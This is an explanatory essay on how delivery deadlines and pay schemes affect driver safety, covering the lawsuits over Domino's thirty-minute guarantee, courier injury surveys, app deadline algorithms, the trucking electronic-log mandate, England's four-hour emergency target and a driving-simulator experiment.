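Domino's ran a toll-free number that took complaints about late service and food but not about reckless driving, according to testimony that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana cited in April 1993. Employees also testified that the company had never collected information on how many accidents or claims its drivers were involved in and had never done a safety study. One said that the guarantee was primarily a marketing program and that the company lacked the budget and staff to tabulate accidents.

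Accidents are not especially hard to count, unlike the qualities that nobody can measure in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Stores and insurers would have known about many of the accidents, but Domino's chose not to measure safety.

One witness testified that Domino's had never measured how long its deliveries took, how many trips combined orders for different addresses, or how many went more than two miles from the store. This is hard to reconcile with the on-time rates the company announced and the mystery customers who timed their orders. Perhaps Domino's knew roughly how often pizzas arrived on time but had never studied what drivers had to do to meet the deadline. Combined orders, for instance, plausibly put pressure on drivers, because the second customer's thirty minutes keep running while the driver serves the first.

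Domino's received warnings that the guarantee was unsafe. Employees testified that they knew some franchisees and colleagues considered it a safety hazard. The company knew of critical reports by a Seattle news station and two national television programs. There was evidence that it believed insurance underwriters regarded the guarantee as unsafe and a cause of claims, and many franchisees had difficulty getting insurance. Field managers debated whether the guarantee was safe, but nobody on the board or the executive team expressed concern. Monaghan wrote in the company newsletter in April 1989 that delivering within thirty minutes should be "a matter of life and death" for every pizza.

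The few published figures on the danger are hard to interpret. The Hustle reports that Domino's confirmed it knew of 20 people who died in 1988 in crashes involving its drivers. The count includes people other than the drivers, regardless of who was at fault, and covers only deaths the company knew about. It can't be converted into a rate without the number of miles driven, deliveries made or hours worked, none of which is given with the figure.

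The National Safe Workplace Institute, an advocacy group, later claimed that Domino's drivers died at about the same rate as miners, or roughly 35 per 100,000 workers. If the institute got that rate by dividing the 20 deaths by the number of drivers, it assumed there were about 57,000 drivers. If some of the 20 people killed were in other vehicles or on foot, the drivers' own death rate was lower. But if many drivers worked only a few evenings a week, a rate per worker understates their risk per hour on the road compared with miners.

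The company also surveyed its drivers in 1984. Seventeen percent said they felt stressed trying to arrive in under thirty minutes, and 10 percent admitted to driving recklessly. The Hustle doesn't say how many drivers answered or how the questions were worded. People may underreport recklessness to their employer, so 10 percent could well be too low. The survey had no comparison group of drivers without a deadline, who might also have admitted to some reckless driving.

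### The company's defense

Domino's mainly argued that its speed came from the kitchen. Monaghan told the Deseret News that 80 percent of delivering a pizza on time was getting it into the oven fast, and that driving speed was "a very insignificant part of it". Wallace said much the same in Roanoke, where his stores aimed to make each pizza within ten minutes and delivered 98 percent on time. The chain sold only two sizes of pizza and used boxes that folded quickly. Its franchise manual stated in capital letters that fast delivery did not come from speeding and reckless driving.

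The company also said it chose and trained its drivers carefully. It claimed to reject two-thirds of applicants, and Monaghan said every driver had to take defensive driving classes. In the Wauchop case, Domino's pointed to a safe-delivery program in effect on the day of the crash. Scott Halvorsen, who owned the store involved, had repeatedly told his drivers to drive safely and didn't penalize them for lateness. The company's lawyers argued that none of the employees who gave depositions regarded the guarantee as dangerous, and that Monaghan's remark about life and death was a figure of speech.

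The argument about the kitchen has some merit, because speeding saves little time on a short trip. Driving two miles takes four minutes at 30 miles an hour and three minutes at 40. Saving a minute in the kitchen is just as useful and safer. Most pizzas could therefore arrive on time without anybody speeding, but when one leaves the kitchen late, only the driver can make up some of the delay. If slow kitchens caused most of the lateness, as Monaghan's figure implies, drivers often started out late through no fault of their own.

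Witnesses testified that Domino's offered to sell driver-training materials to its franchisees but didn't require them to buy any, and never checked whether they had safe-driving programs. Monaghan called Domino's "the safest delivery company in the world", but employees testified that it had never compiled accident counts. It would have needed those counts and its competitors' figures to know whether he was right.

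Pizza Hut, the main rival, aimed to make a pizza within 14 minutes and deliver it within a normal drive of eight, for a total of 22, but it guaranteed no time and accepted that bad weather or traffic would cause delays. One of its regional marketing managers told Levin that the company had followed delivery drivers in Florida with video cameras and found that they sped and failed to stop at intersections when under pressure to meet a promised time. This is the most direct observation of driving in the dispute, but it came from a competitor's marketing office and included no numbers.

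### The lawsuits, from Pittsburgh to St. Louis

In October 1985 a store near Pittsburgh handed a teenage driver a pizza twenty-three minutes after the customer ordered it. He accelerated out of the parking lot without yielding and hit Frank and Mary Jean Kranack's car, injuring them both. A manager then allegedly took the pizza from the driver's car and gave it to another driver, saying there was still time. The Kranacks' lawyer, Kenneth Behrend, gave this account to The Hustle many years later. If it is accurate, the manager was trying to avoid giving the pizza away, because late pizzas were free in 1985.

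Behrend argued that the thirty-minute policy was itself negligent, which gave him a way to sue the company as well as the driver and the store. He organized a group of lawyers with similar cases and estimated that people had filed at least 200 lawsuits against Domino's by 1990. Anonymous employees sent him company documents, from which he learned that in the most common crash, a driver overshot a house, reversed and hit the car behind. This looks more like a mistake made in a hurry than a risk the driver chose to take. The deadline may be only partly responsible, because anyone delivering to unfamiliar addresses will sometimes miss a house.

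Susan Wauchop died after a crash in Granger, Indiana, in May 1990. Newspapers reported that a Domino's truck had hit her, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, Christopher Braden was driving a car he supplied himself. Halvorsen's family had inspected it, and Domino's had never seen it. Who supplied the car mattered to the lawsuit because a company that doesn't own the vehicle, employ the driver or run the store can argue that somebody else was responsible for the crash.

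Her family sued Monaghan personally as well as the company. There was evidence that in May 1992 he had decided on his own to end the guarantee and then changed his mind. He said in his deposition that he could end it that same afternoon. For the purposes of the ruling, Judge Miller assumed that Monaghan could end the policy at will and that it had contributed to the crash, but he still dismissed the claim against Monaghan. Under Indiana law, an executive isn't liable for a company's wrongdoing merely because of his position. The law required some further connection to the crash, and the judge didn't accept that setting the policy was enough.

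The company fared worse in April, when the judge refused its request to reject the family's claim for punitive damages without a trial. Punitive damages punish a defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. To award them, Indiana law required clear and convincing evidence that Domino's knew its policy would probably injure people and was indifferent to the consequences. The judge found that a jury could reasonably conclude from the warnings, and from the company's failure to look into them, that it had consciously disregarded the danger. He added that the evidence could also support an innocent explanation, and that choosing between the two was the jury's job. Domino's settled with the family for $2.8 million in May 1993, before a jury decided the question.

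Juries reached opposite results in two other cases from about this time. In Delaware, jurors awarded a couple $645,000 after a Domino's vehicle hit their car. In West Virginia, jurors rejected a couple's claim that the guarantee had caused a Domino's driver to hit them.

The case that ended the guarantee began with a crash in St. Louis in 1989, in which Jean Kinder suffered head and spinal injuries. The Domino's driver and Kinder each testified that the other had run a red light, according to a later Deseret News report, though several accounts, including the Los Angeles Times report, say the driver ran it. In December 1993 a jury awarded Kinder $750,000 for her losses and $78 million in punitive damages, which suggests that the jurors believed her about the light. The punitive award was 104 times the compensation and equal to the refunds that customers had reportedly received for late pizzas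 the year before.

Domino's withdrew the guarantee on the Tuesday after the jury's Friday verdict. Monaghan said that the company had been debating the policy for years and that the verdict had finally prompted the decision. Domino's instead offered a refund to any customer dissatisfied for any reason. Monaghan never conceded that the guarantee was dangerous. In a full-page newspaper advertisement, which the Deseret News quoted, he wrote that the company's commitment to safety would not be convincing while it ran a program that some customers "deem to be unsafe". The marketing director for 26 Utah stores said that sales hadn't suffered in the first week and that her company had already sometimes suspended the guarantee in bad winter weather.

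Domino's asked for a new trial and threatened to appeal the $78 million award, and in 1994 Kinder settled for a sum that a company spokesman described only as "far less". Behrend said the Kranack case also settled after the St. Louis verdict, more than eight years after the crash.

### Liability for control and liability for the incentive

An injured person can try to hold a company like Domino's responsible in two ways. Under vicarious liability, the company pays for the driver's negligence because it controls the business that employs the driver. It hardly matters whether the driver was negligent because of rushing or for some other reason. Under a direct negligence claim, the company is liable for its own conduct, such as adopting a policy that encourages drivers to take risks. Behrend's lawsuits made direct negligence claims, but the best-known rulings on Domino's since 1993 have mostly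 been about control.

Eight days after the guarantee's withdrawal, the Florida District Court of Appeal decided *Parker v. Domino's Pizza, Inc* (1993). A driver for a franchisee had crashed into another vehicle, and a third vehicle hit two members of the Parker family who went to help the victims. The trial judge had ruled that Domino's could not be liable because its franchise agreement called the franchisee an independent contractor. The appeal judges reversed this, holding that liability depended on whether Domino's had the right to control how the franchisee did its work, whatever the agreement called it. They listed two dozen requirements in the agreement, including one that limited delivery zones to areas where a pizza could feasibly arrive within thirty minutes. They also quoted the operating manual's promise of delivery in that time. The judges treated the deadline as evidence of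 control, alongside rules on furniture, signs and bookkeeping, and did not consider whether it made drivers hurry.

A Texas appeals court took a narrower view of control in *Domino's Pizza, LLC v. Reddy* (2015). A delivery driver's defective vehicle had caused a crash that killed one person and seriously injured others, and a jury had held Domino's liable. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that the court overturned the verdict because Domino's had only set minimum standards, such as periodic inspections of drivers' vehicles, and left the franchisee to decide how to meet them. The power to check on a franchisee or even terminate the franchise didn't by itself amount to control over the conduct that caused the injury.

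The Pennsylvania case *Coryell v. Morris* arose from a collision between a delivery driver and a motorcyclist, Clarence Coryell. A jury awarded Coryell and his wife $2,109,553 and held Domino's vicariously liable. According to Tractenberg's *Is Vicarious Liability a Legal Question When It Comes to Franchises?*, the state's Superior Court ruled for Domino's in 2023. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the jury's verdict on January 31, 2025. Domino's had argued that control was a legal question for a judge, but the court noted that Pennsylvania juries often decide such matters, according to Lathrop GPM's *Pennsylvania appellate court affirms finding of vicarious liability against franchisor*.

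The full court found that Domino's had managed the store down to its smallest details. Duane Morris' *Pennsylvania Court Finds Franchisor Vicariously Liable for Acts of Franchisee Employees* (2025) lists examples such as the length of employees' fingernails, the cash a driver could carry and the number of digital clocks on display. Domino's has asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to hear an appeal. The International Franchise Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the request in their *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae*.

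Rules like these can discourage a company from supervising safety. If Domino's had required and monitored driver training, a plaintiff could have cited that as evidence of control. It left training to its franchisees instead, which the Wauchop family could cite as evidence of indifference. Under *Reddy*, general safety standards don't amount to control, which reduces the problem, but *Coryell* increases it in Pennsylvania. A direct negligence claim avoids part of the problem because it concerns the dangerous incentive the company created, so the company can't escape the claim simply by keeping its distance from the people who respond to that incentive.

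The direct claim has recently made progress against app-based delivery companies, which usually have no franchisees to control. In September 2026 an Indiana appeals court revived a negligence claim against DoorDash. According to Law360's *DoorDash Incentivizes Speeding Drivers, Ind. Panel Says*, the court held that the company may owe a duty of care to motorists who allege that its business practices harmed them by rewarding speed and the use of its app while driving. The plaintiff must still prove that DoorDash failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the crash. The ruling matters for the design of incentives because it allows a claim based on what a company rewards, even if the company never told anyone to speed.

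### Whether the guarantee raised the crash rate

The court records are good evidence of the terms of the guarantee, who paid when a pizza was late and what warnings Domino's received, but much weaker evidence that the guarantee made crashes more frequent. Every lawsuit starts with a crash, so the records leave out the millions of deliveries without one, and lawyers choose the cases they expect to win. Two hundred lawsuits would be alarming for a chain that made a few million deliveries, but less so for one that made hundreds of millions. Juries also decide about one crash at a time, so the jurors in St. Louis and West Virginia could both have been right about their cases whether or not the guarantee raised the average crash rate.

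The comparison with miners doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee either, because delivery work is dangerous without one. The Hustle cites official figures for 2022, nearly three decades after Domino's withdrew the guarantee. That year, workers who drive and sell, a group that includes delivery drivers, died on the job at a rate of 14.6 per 100,000, compared with 11.7 for miners. Measuring the guarantee's effect would require comparing Domino's drivers with similar drivers on similar roads who had no guarantee to meet.

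Domino's was in a good position to make that comparison. The Spokane stores had dropped the refund while others kept it, and in December 1993 the whole chain dropped the guarantee within days. The company could have compared crashes per delivery across stores or before and after the change, and checked how long after the order each driver in a crash had left the store. If the cutoff caused crashes, they should have been unusually common among drivers who left with barely enough time. The Kranack driver, with seven minutes left, fits this prediction, but one case recalled by a plaintiff's lawyer can't confirm it. The insurers' reported view that the guarantee caused claims deserves more weight, since insurers see many crashes and lose money if they misjudge the risk. But their view survives only as testimony about what Domino's believed they thought, without the claims data behind it.

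Courts can sometimes force a company to produce the missing crash data. Winthrop Elliott lost a leg after a DoorDash driver crashed into him in Colorado, and his lawsuit alleges that the company knows its platform gives drivers a reason to rush. A judge ordered DoorDash to hand over collision claims and reports involving its drivers, and the state's Supreme Court let the order stand in May 2023, according to The Denver Gazette's *DoorDash must produce data on driver crashes, Colorado Supreme Court agrees* (2023). Those files could make it possible to count crashes, which Domino's never did. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of deliveries, and linking the crashes to a deadline would require knowing how much time each driver had left.

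## Injury surveys and natural experiments in timed work

Domino's never tabulated its drivers' crashes, but universities and city agencies now survey couriers about theirs. In September 2026, the public health school of the City University of New York (CUNY) released a survey of people who deliver food for apps in the city. These couriers were injured at more than five times the national rate (CUNY SPH, *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate*, 2026). They also said that the apps' control over the pace and conditions of their work severely harmed their health.

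Much of that gap would probably exist without any deadline, because a national rate includes people who sit at desks, while couriers work in traffic, often on two wheels. Parcel delivery is a closer comparison. The New York City Comptroller found 8.3 injuries per 100 employees at last-mile facilities, the depots that send parcels to customers, against 2.4 for private employers nationally. If the CUNY researchers used a similar national figure, the food couriers' rate was above 12 per 100. Some of the remaining difference may come from the method, since a survey can pick up injuries that employers didn't record.

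Reported accident rates also depend on how the question is worded. Among the 750 couriers in *Factors Associated with Road Accidents among Brazilian Motorcycle Couriers*, 37.1 percent reported a road accident in the previous twelve months, but only 10.9 percent reported a serious one. Almost 80 percent said they rode even when very tired, which is dangerous with or without a deadline.

### Hourly pay and the fear of deactivation in New York

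New York City is a useful case because it changed how delivery apps pay couriers. The city's *Delivery Worker Study* (2022), which drew partly on a field survey of more than 400 workers, estimated that restaurant couriers earned $14.18 an hour with tips and $7.09 without, before $3.06 in expenses. It also found high rates of injury. A minimum-pay law took effect in 2023, and apps must now pay $22.13 an hour for time spent on deliveries and for part of the time couriers are signed in between them.

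In October 2026 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reported that delivery work was still dangerous, though the new law should have slowed couriers down if they had rushed only to fit more paid deliveries into an hour. The department argued that workers rush and take risks because they fear deactivation, which *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes as an app barring them for good or locking them out of scheduling shifts. One courier said DoorDash told him he "wasn't driving his car fast enough" before it deactivated him. Another said the app Relay deactivated him when he reported that a car had hit him.

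The hourly minimum may have given the apps a new reason to care about speed. When couriers are paid a fixed amount per delivery, a slow courier mostly loses his own money. When an app pays by the hour, it pays for his extra minutes and has more to gain from replacing him. The apps also began to schedule shifts after the law took effect, so they could also withhold shifts.

Couriers usually don't know how slow they can be before it counts against them. *They Migrated to New York for Work* (Khafagy and Garza, 2026) follows José Yos, who kept delivering through a July heat emergency while smoke from Canadian wildfires covered the city. Yos had reserved his Uber Eats hours a week ahead, and he worried that taking longer than usual would lower his rating and put his account at risk.

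Unlike Domino's thirty-minute limit, a hidden cutoff makes couriers hurry on many trips, not just the few that run close to a known time. Suppose $F(t)$ is the courier's estimate of the probability that a trip of $t$ minutes is slow enough to lose the courier the account, and $L$ is the account's value. The expected loss, $L \cdot F(t)$, grows gradually with $t$ even if the app applies a sharp limit, because the courier doesn't know where the limit is. $L$ is also much larger than a $3 refund, particularly for someone with no other job. *A Price Too High*, a study of injury and assault among New York couriers, notes that many appear to depend on the apps for their entire living.

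One weakness in the city's evidence is that couriers who file complaints are not typical and may misjudge why an app dropped them. The department also favors stronger protection from deactivation. Comparing crashes per delivery before and after 2023 would better test whether hourly pay made the streets safer, though the move to scheduled shifts would complicate the comparison.

### Late penalties and risky riding in Asia

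Police in Shanghai counted 325 traffic accidents involving parcel and food couriers in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries, compared with 117 accidents in all of 2017. TechNode's *上半年上海快递、外卖行业交通事故325起 饿了么占34.2%* (2019) links the increase to couriers rushing to meet time limits, when the big platforms usually promised delivery in thirty minutes. The annual rate had risen more than fivefold, but the delivery business was also growing quickly, and more couriers making more trips will have more accidents even if they ride no faster. Police also seem to have rarely counted crashes in which nobody was hurt, since there were almost as many injuries as accidents, so a change in what people reported could have affected the total.

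Riders often blame time pressure for their crashes. *Driver Safety in Meal Deliveries*, a supplement to a study of how to reduce crashes, collects accounts from injured riders. One, who worked for the Indian platform Zomato, described repeated calls telling riders they were late and might face a penalty. The rider said the phone kept buzzing and that "we speed and put our lives in danger". The calls distract riders as well as pressuring them to speed, so they can lead to both hurried errors and deliberate risks.

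Riders interviewed in *Health and health management among motorcycle-based food delivery workers in South Korea* also described both routes to harm. Some felt anxious as the food cooled and sped up or wove between cars, which sometimes led to a crash. One said that riders always push to the front at a red light because they want to go fast. Another glanced at the phone, looked up to find the car ahead stopped, and braked too late. Cooling food is at most a soft deadline, so if it can make riders speed, removing a late penalty would not remove all of the hurry.

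*Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources and is the most complete recent summary of the Chinese research. It describes a survey in Hangzhou in which riders took serious risks even when they thought a crash was likely, largely because of income pressure and strict time limits. This is more consistent with riders choosing to take risks than with riders being unaware of the danger. But riders who tell a researcher why they ran a red light have an obvious reason to mention the platform's rules before their own impatience.

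Long hours are a serious alternative to time pressure as an explanation for riders' crashes. In a Guangzhou survey that Xu and colleagues cite, the median rider worked 63 hours a week, and about 41 percent had symptoms of cumulative fatigue. Someone who works 63 hours a week instead of 40 is on the job over 50 percent longer, so the risk per year would be higher even if the risk per hour were the same. Fatigue probably raises the risk per hour too. *Exploring the factors affecting electric bicycle riders' working conditions and crash involvement* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2023) related crashes in Ningbo to the number of orders a rider carried out. A rider with more orders can have a tighter schedule but also travels more miles.

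Xu and colleagues warn that most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that they survey each rider only once. Riders may feel more pressure after a crash because they have fallen behind on income. Riders who are unhappy with the job may also report both more pressure and more crashes. The review calls it plausible that platform rules lead to injury through time pressure, but does not call this established.

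In *Delivery workers’ subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents*, 88 percent of the delivery workers wore helmets, though running red lights was a familiar problem. Wearing a helmet takes almost no time, because a rider can leave it on while handing over the food, but waiting at a light can take minutes. General carelessness doesn't easily explain the difference, since careless workers should have neglected both precautions. Some of the difference may also come from who benefits, because a helmet protects the wearer, while stopping at a light partly protects other people.

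### How an app decides what counts as late

Domino's used the same thirty-minute limit for every order, while an app calculates a time for each one. The delivery platform in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) adds up the expected time to prepare the food, match the order with a courier and travel. In the paper, an order counts as delayed only if it arrives at least 20 minutes after the quoted time. In its simulations, a surge in demand can also slow later orders. Matching takes longest shortly after the surge, because the queue needs time to build up, so a customer who orders after the rush may still have to wait for a courier who is busy with another order.

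The courier controls only part of the delivery time. *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) criticizes dispatch models that treat pickup and delivery as a single period. When a restaurant is slow, the rider has less time for the road. With a 40-minute limit and a 15-minute ride, a rider who waits ten minutes at the restaurant has 15 minutes to spare. If the food takes 30 minutes, the rider will be five minutes late unless they make up the time on the road, for example by running a red light.

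Some platforms give riders extra time when a restaurant is slow. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) said they could report a slow restaurant up to twice and get six more minutes each time. In the example above, two reports would turn minus five minutes into plus seven. But the extension applied only to the delayed order, so a rider carrying three orders could still be late with the other two. The system also sometimes failed at peak hours.

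Delivery deadlines in China also became shorter. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* brought the subject to a wide public with an investigation by Lai Youxuan, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery riders, trapped in the system"). Lai reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the magazine that riders had helped to shorten the deadlines by breaking traffic rules to avoid being late, because the algorithm learned from their trip data that deliveries could be faster.

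A small invented example shows how the loop can run without anybody intending it. Riders facing a limit of $D_n$ minutes aim to finish 10 percent early, so as to be safe from the penalty. The app then sets the next limit 5 percent above the average of recent trips. The new limit is

$$D_{n+1} = 1.05 \times 0.90 \times D_n = 0.945\, D_n.$$

A limit of 40 minutes falls to about 30 after five rounds. It keeps falling until riders can't or won't go any faster, when more of them are late and the average trip time stops dropping. The app's designers may think they are being generous the whole time because each limit is longer than the average trip. But trip records normally show how long a trip took, not whether the rider ran red lights.

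The outcome depends on the size of the margin. If the app added a margin of 15 percent instead of 5, a limit that started close to a careful rider's time would get longer, and riders would stop hurrying once they could finish early at a normal pace. The app could also exclude trips that were faster than the law allows, though it would need data on the route and the traffic lights.

The *Renwu* figures don't prove that the loop caused the shorter limits. Platforms also improved their dispatching and signed up more restaurants and riders, both of which can shorten a trip without anyone speeding. Later studies repeat the complaint more often than they test the mechanism. *Life against algorithmic management*, a study of burnout among riders, describes platforms as frequently shortening delivery times, and *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services*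 (2025) cites Lai on the danger of strict deadlines. That paper also attributes peak-hour delays to congestion and too few couriers, which would make riders late even if the limit never changed. A proper test would compare the limits for the same route before and after a group of riders sped up, and only the platforms have the records for this.

### Separating a deadline from piece pay

Most of the couriers in these surveys had two reasons to hurry, tight delivery windows and piece pay. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a study of Chinese riders published in July 2026, treats these as separate pressures. Tight windows push riders into dangerous riding, and piece pay encourages them to skip rest and work longer than is safe.

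Piece pay rewards speed even when nothing is late. Suppose a courier earns $5 for a delivery that takes 20 minutes, or $15 an hour. If another order is always waiting, saving one minute on every trip raises this to about $15.79 an hour. Each saved minute is worth about 25 cents, whether the customer expected the food in ten minutes or fifty. This is a time-to-completion reward, so it encourages speed on every trip, unlike a late penalty with a known cutoff.

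If piece pay is the main cause of risky riding, riders should take about the same risks throughout a busy shift, rather than mostly on trips with little time left. Surveys rarely record how many minutes a rider had left when something went wrong, so researchers can seldom use them to tell these patterns apart.

Comparing employed riders with gig riders gives slightly better evidence. The Road Safety Awards summarize a paper in the journal *Safety Science* in which 25 percent of gig riders reported a collision that damaged their vehicle, compared with 7 percent of employed riders. For collisions that injured someone, the figures were 11 and 6 percent. The researchers attributed the difference partly to pay per delivery and partly to companies taking less care of gig riders' safety. Gig riders also reported incentives to ride in wet and icy conditions.

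These large differences have many possible causes besides pay. An employer can choose the vehicles, train the riders and tell them to stay in when the roads freeze. The two groups may also differ in age, hours and the streets they work. Riders who have to pay for repairs may remember damage better, which could help explain why the gap is wider for damage than for injuries. Employed riders can also have delivery times to meet, so the comparison measures the effect of a type of job, and the deadline is only one part of that job.

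### Truckers and the electronic log

Truck drivers in the United States work under a deadline meant to keep them safe. Federal rules let a driver hauling goods drive for up to 11 hours, generally within 14 hours of coming on duty, and then require 10 hours off. The 14-hour window generally keeps running while a warehouse loads the truck. A driver who loses three hours at the dock may have to park an hour short of the destination and deliver the next day.

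For decades many drivers recorded their hours on paper, and a driver who was running late could record fewer hours than he had worked. In December 2017 the government began to require most of them to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically, and strict enforcement followed in April 2018. The limit on hours stayed the same, but it became much harder to break without anyone noticing.

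Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, used the electronic logging mandate as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that affects some people and not others. Many large trucking companies had installed electronic logs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Small companies and independent owner-operators often still used paper. The researchers compared how the two groups' records changed after enforcement began.

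Drivers at the small companies broke the hours rules much less often after the mandate. Their crashes did not fall relative to those of the large carriers, although less tired drivers should crash less. Citations for unsafe driving, including speeding, went up. Scott, Balthrop and Miller concluded that drivers were trying to make up for lost productive time.

The arithmetic makes that plausible. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, and hide the extra hour, now has 11 hours and needs to average about 65. The device closed off one dangerous shortcut, driving while overtired, but left open another, speeding, which doesn't require falsifying anything.

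This is stronger evidence than a survey because it doesn't rely on drivers' accounts of their own behavior, and drivers didn't choose when enforcement changed. It still assumes that small carriers would have followed the same trend as large ones if enforcement hadn't changed. That may not hold, because freight was booming in 2018 and an owner-operator gains more directly from an extra load than a driver on a big company's payroll. Many large carriers also limit their trucks' speed mechanically or electronically, so their drivers couldn't have sped up much in response to the boom. Inspectors may also have changed what they looked for once logs became quicker to check, which could have affected citations but hardly the number of crashes.

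The effect of the deadline is also hard to separate from the effect of pay. Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, so losing an hour lowers their income unless they make up the distance. Drivers on an hourly wage would have had much less reason to drive faster when their working day got shorter. The study's result is therefore best read as the effect of a firmer time limit on people already rewarded for covering distance.

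### What truckers' pay does on its own

*Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) examined a large trucking firm that raised its drivers' wages by an average of 39.1 percent in February 1997. After adjusting for experience, crashes became less frequent among drivers who worked there both before and after the raise. Better pay also kept more of the older and more experienced drivers at the firm.

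Higher pay per mile can make driving safer, even though it also gives drivers a reason to cover more miles, and faster. A driver who can support a family on a reasonable number of miles doesn't need to squeeze in another hundred, and has a better job to lose after a crash. The amount of pay can therefore matter as much as whether it is tied to output, which complicates any simple rule that paying for output makes people reckless. However, the study covered only one firm, and other changes there around the same time could account for some of the improvement.

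Unpaid waiting seems to make matters worse. Williamson and Friswell (2013), in *The Effect of External Non-Driving Factors*, surveyed 475 long-distance drivers at Australian truck stops. Those who had to queue without pay worked the longest hours, drove the farthest and were the most likely to report fatigue. The study measured tiredness rather than crashes, and drivers with the worst contracts may also have had the worst schedules. Still, the pattern resembles that of the courier stuck at a slow restaurant, because someone else causes the delay and the driver bears the consequences on the road.

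### England's four-hour emergency target

The best evidence against distrusting hard deadlines in general comes from hospitals. In the early 2000s, the English health service set a target for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly every patient within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 percent from 2004 and 95 percent from 2010, and managers were under heavy pressure to meet it.

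Much as the theory predicts, hospitals responded to the cutoff by moving an unusually large number of patients out of the emergency department just before four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this spike to estimate the target's effects. They inferred what the distribution of waits would have been without the target, using waits far enough from four hours to be little affected by it. Comparing this distribution with the actual one showed which waits the target had shortened and by how much.

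The target cut waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also ordered more treatment in the emergency department and admitted more people to wards, which cost money and may not always have been medically necessary. Deaths among affected patients fell by about 14 percent. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared patients by severity of condition and hospitals by crowding. The pattern suggested that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives.

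The four-hour target differs from a pizza guarantee in several ways. Delay is dangerous to a sick person, so the deadline pushed hospitals toward something patients needed. Most of a four-hour visit is waiting, and a hospital can shorten the wait for a bed, a scan or a doctor without hurrying the examination, while a courier who has picked up the food can shorten almost nothing except the ride. The penalty also fell on an organization that could reduce delays by adding staff or freeing beds.

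The target also allowed 2 or 5 percent of patients to stay longer, which gave doctors some room to keep a complicated case under observation. When a department did take a shortcut, the easiest one was to admit the patient to a ward, which is expensive but usually safe, whereas a late driver has no similarly safe shortcut.

The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the target did not affect patients far from the four-hour mark, which may not hold. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, hurrying no longer helps staff meet the target, so they may turn to somebody who can still be seen in time. If the patients who had already missed the deadline did worse as a result, the 14 percent figure would overstate the overall benefit.

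Something like this happened at Stafford Hospital, where the Healthcare Commission, England's health regulator, investigated high death rates. In 2009 the Commission reported that the hospital had moved doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who had waited almost four hours. Stafford was short of staff, but its managers pressed for the target anyway, so doctors could save time for one patient only by taking it from another. One badly run hospital doesn't cancel out an average gain across the country.

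## Laboratory experiments on people in a hurry

Couriers and truckers who hurry often also work long hours or earn by the trip, so it is hard to tell how much of their risky driving comes from the time limit. In a laboratory, researchers can give similar people the same task and set a tight deadline for only some of them. They can also separately vary the deadline and the reward for meeting it.

### Fourteen minutes in a driving simulator

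*The Use of a Driving Simulator to Determine How Time Pressures Impact Driver Aggressiveness* (Knodler, Samuel and Fitzpatrick, 2017) describes an experiment in which 36 people in Massachusetts drove the same virtual route. Most of it was a two-lane road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, and it had nine sets of traffic lights. The 12 drivers in the control group knew they would get $30 and drove as they normally would. The other 24 expected $30 only if they finished on time without a crash or a ticket, and $15 otherwise. Half of these had 16 minutes and half had 14. Messages on the screen at each quarter of the route showed how much of their time they had used.

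About 85 percent of the control drivers finished within 16 minutes, but only about 15 percent finished within 14. A driver given 16 minutes could therefore probably drive normally and still get the $30, while a driver given 14 probably couldn't.

| Measure | No time limit | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed near two crosswalks (mph) | 39.8 | 41.1 | 46.6 |
| Average speed at the next checkpoint (mph) | 45.3 | 46.5 | 50.8 |
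| Average gap in oncoming traffic accepted for a left turn (seconds) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Drivers who passed a slow truck | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 11 |
| Yellow lights driven through | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 15 of 22 |

The 14-minute group differed significantly from the control group on every measure in the table. The 16-minute group fell between the other two on each measure, but none of its differences was statistically significant. This fits the idea that pressure depends on slack. The 14-minute drivers set off at roughly the same speed as everyone else and became clearly faster only after the first message about their progress.

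The experiment has some weaknesses. Knodler and colleagues describe the assignment to groups as random, but they report that the first 12 drivers formed the control group because their times were needed to set the two limits. The groups matched closely in age and sex, and the 14-minute group reported the least aggressive driving habits beforehand, so it probably didn't have the most reckless drivers to begin with. Some of the counts are also small. One in 12 drivers passed in one group and five in 11 in another, and by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time.

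The yellow-light results are also hard to interpret, since some of the hurried drivers may have gone through because they were already going too fast to stop comfortably. Each light changed when the driver was four seconds away, and a driver doing 50 miles an hour has to brake about 11 percent harder to stop from there than one doing 45.

The most serious problem is that a crash cost the driver $15, the same as arriving late, so a driver who was sure to be late had nothing more to lose by crashing. Knodler and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerated some of their results. The Queue of Cars problem has a similar payoff. Real drivers fear injury, which no simulator can reproduce. Knodler and colleagues give no collision counts, so their evidence is about risky maneuvers, not crashes.

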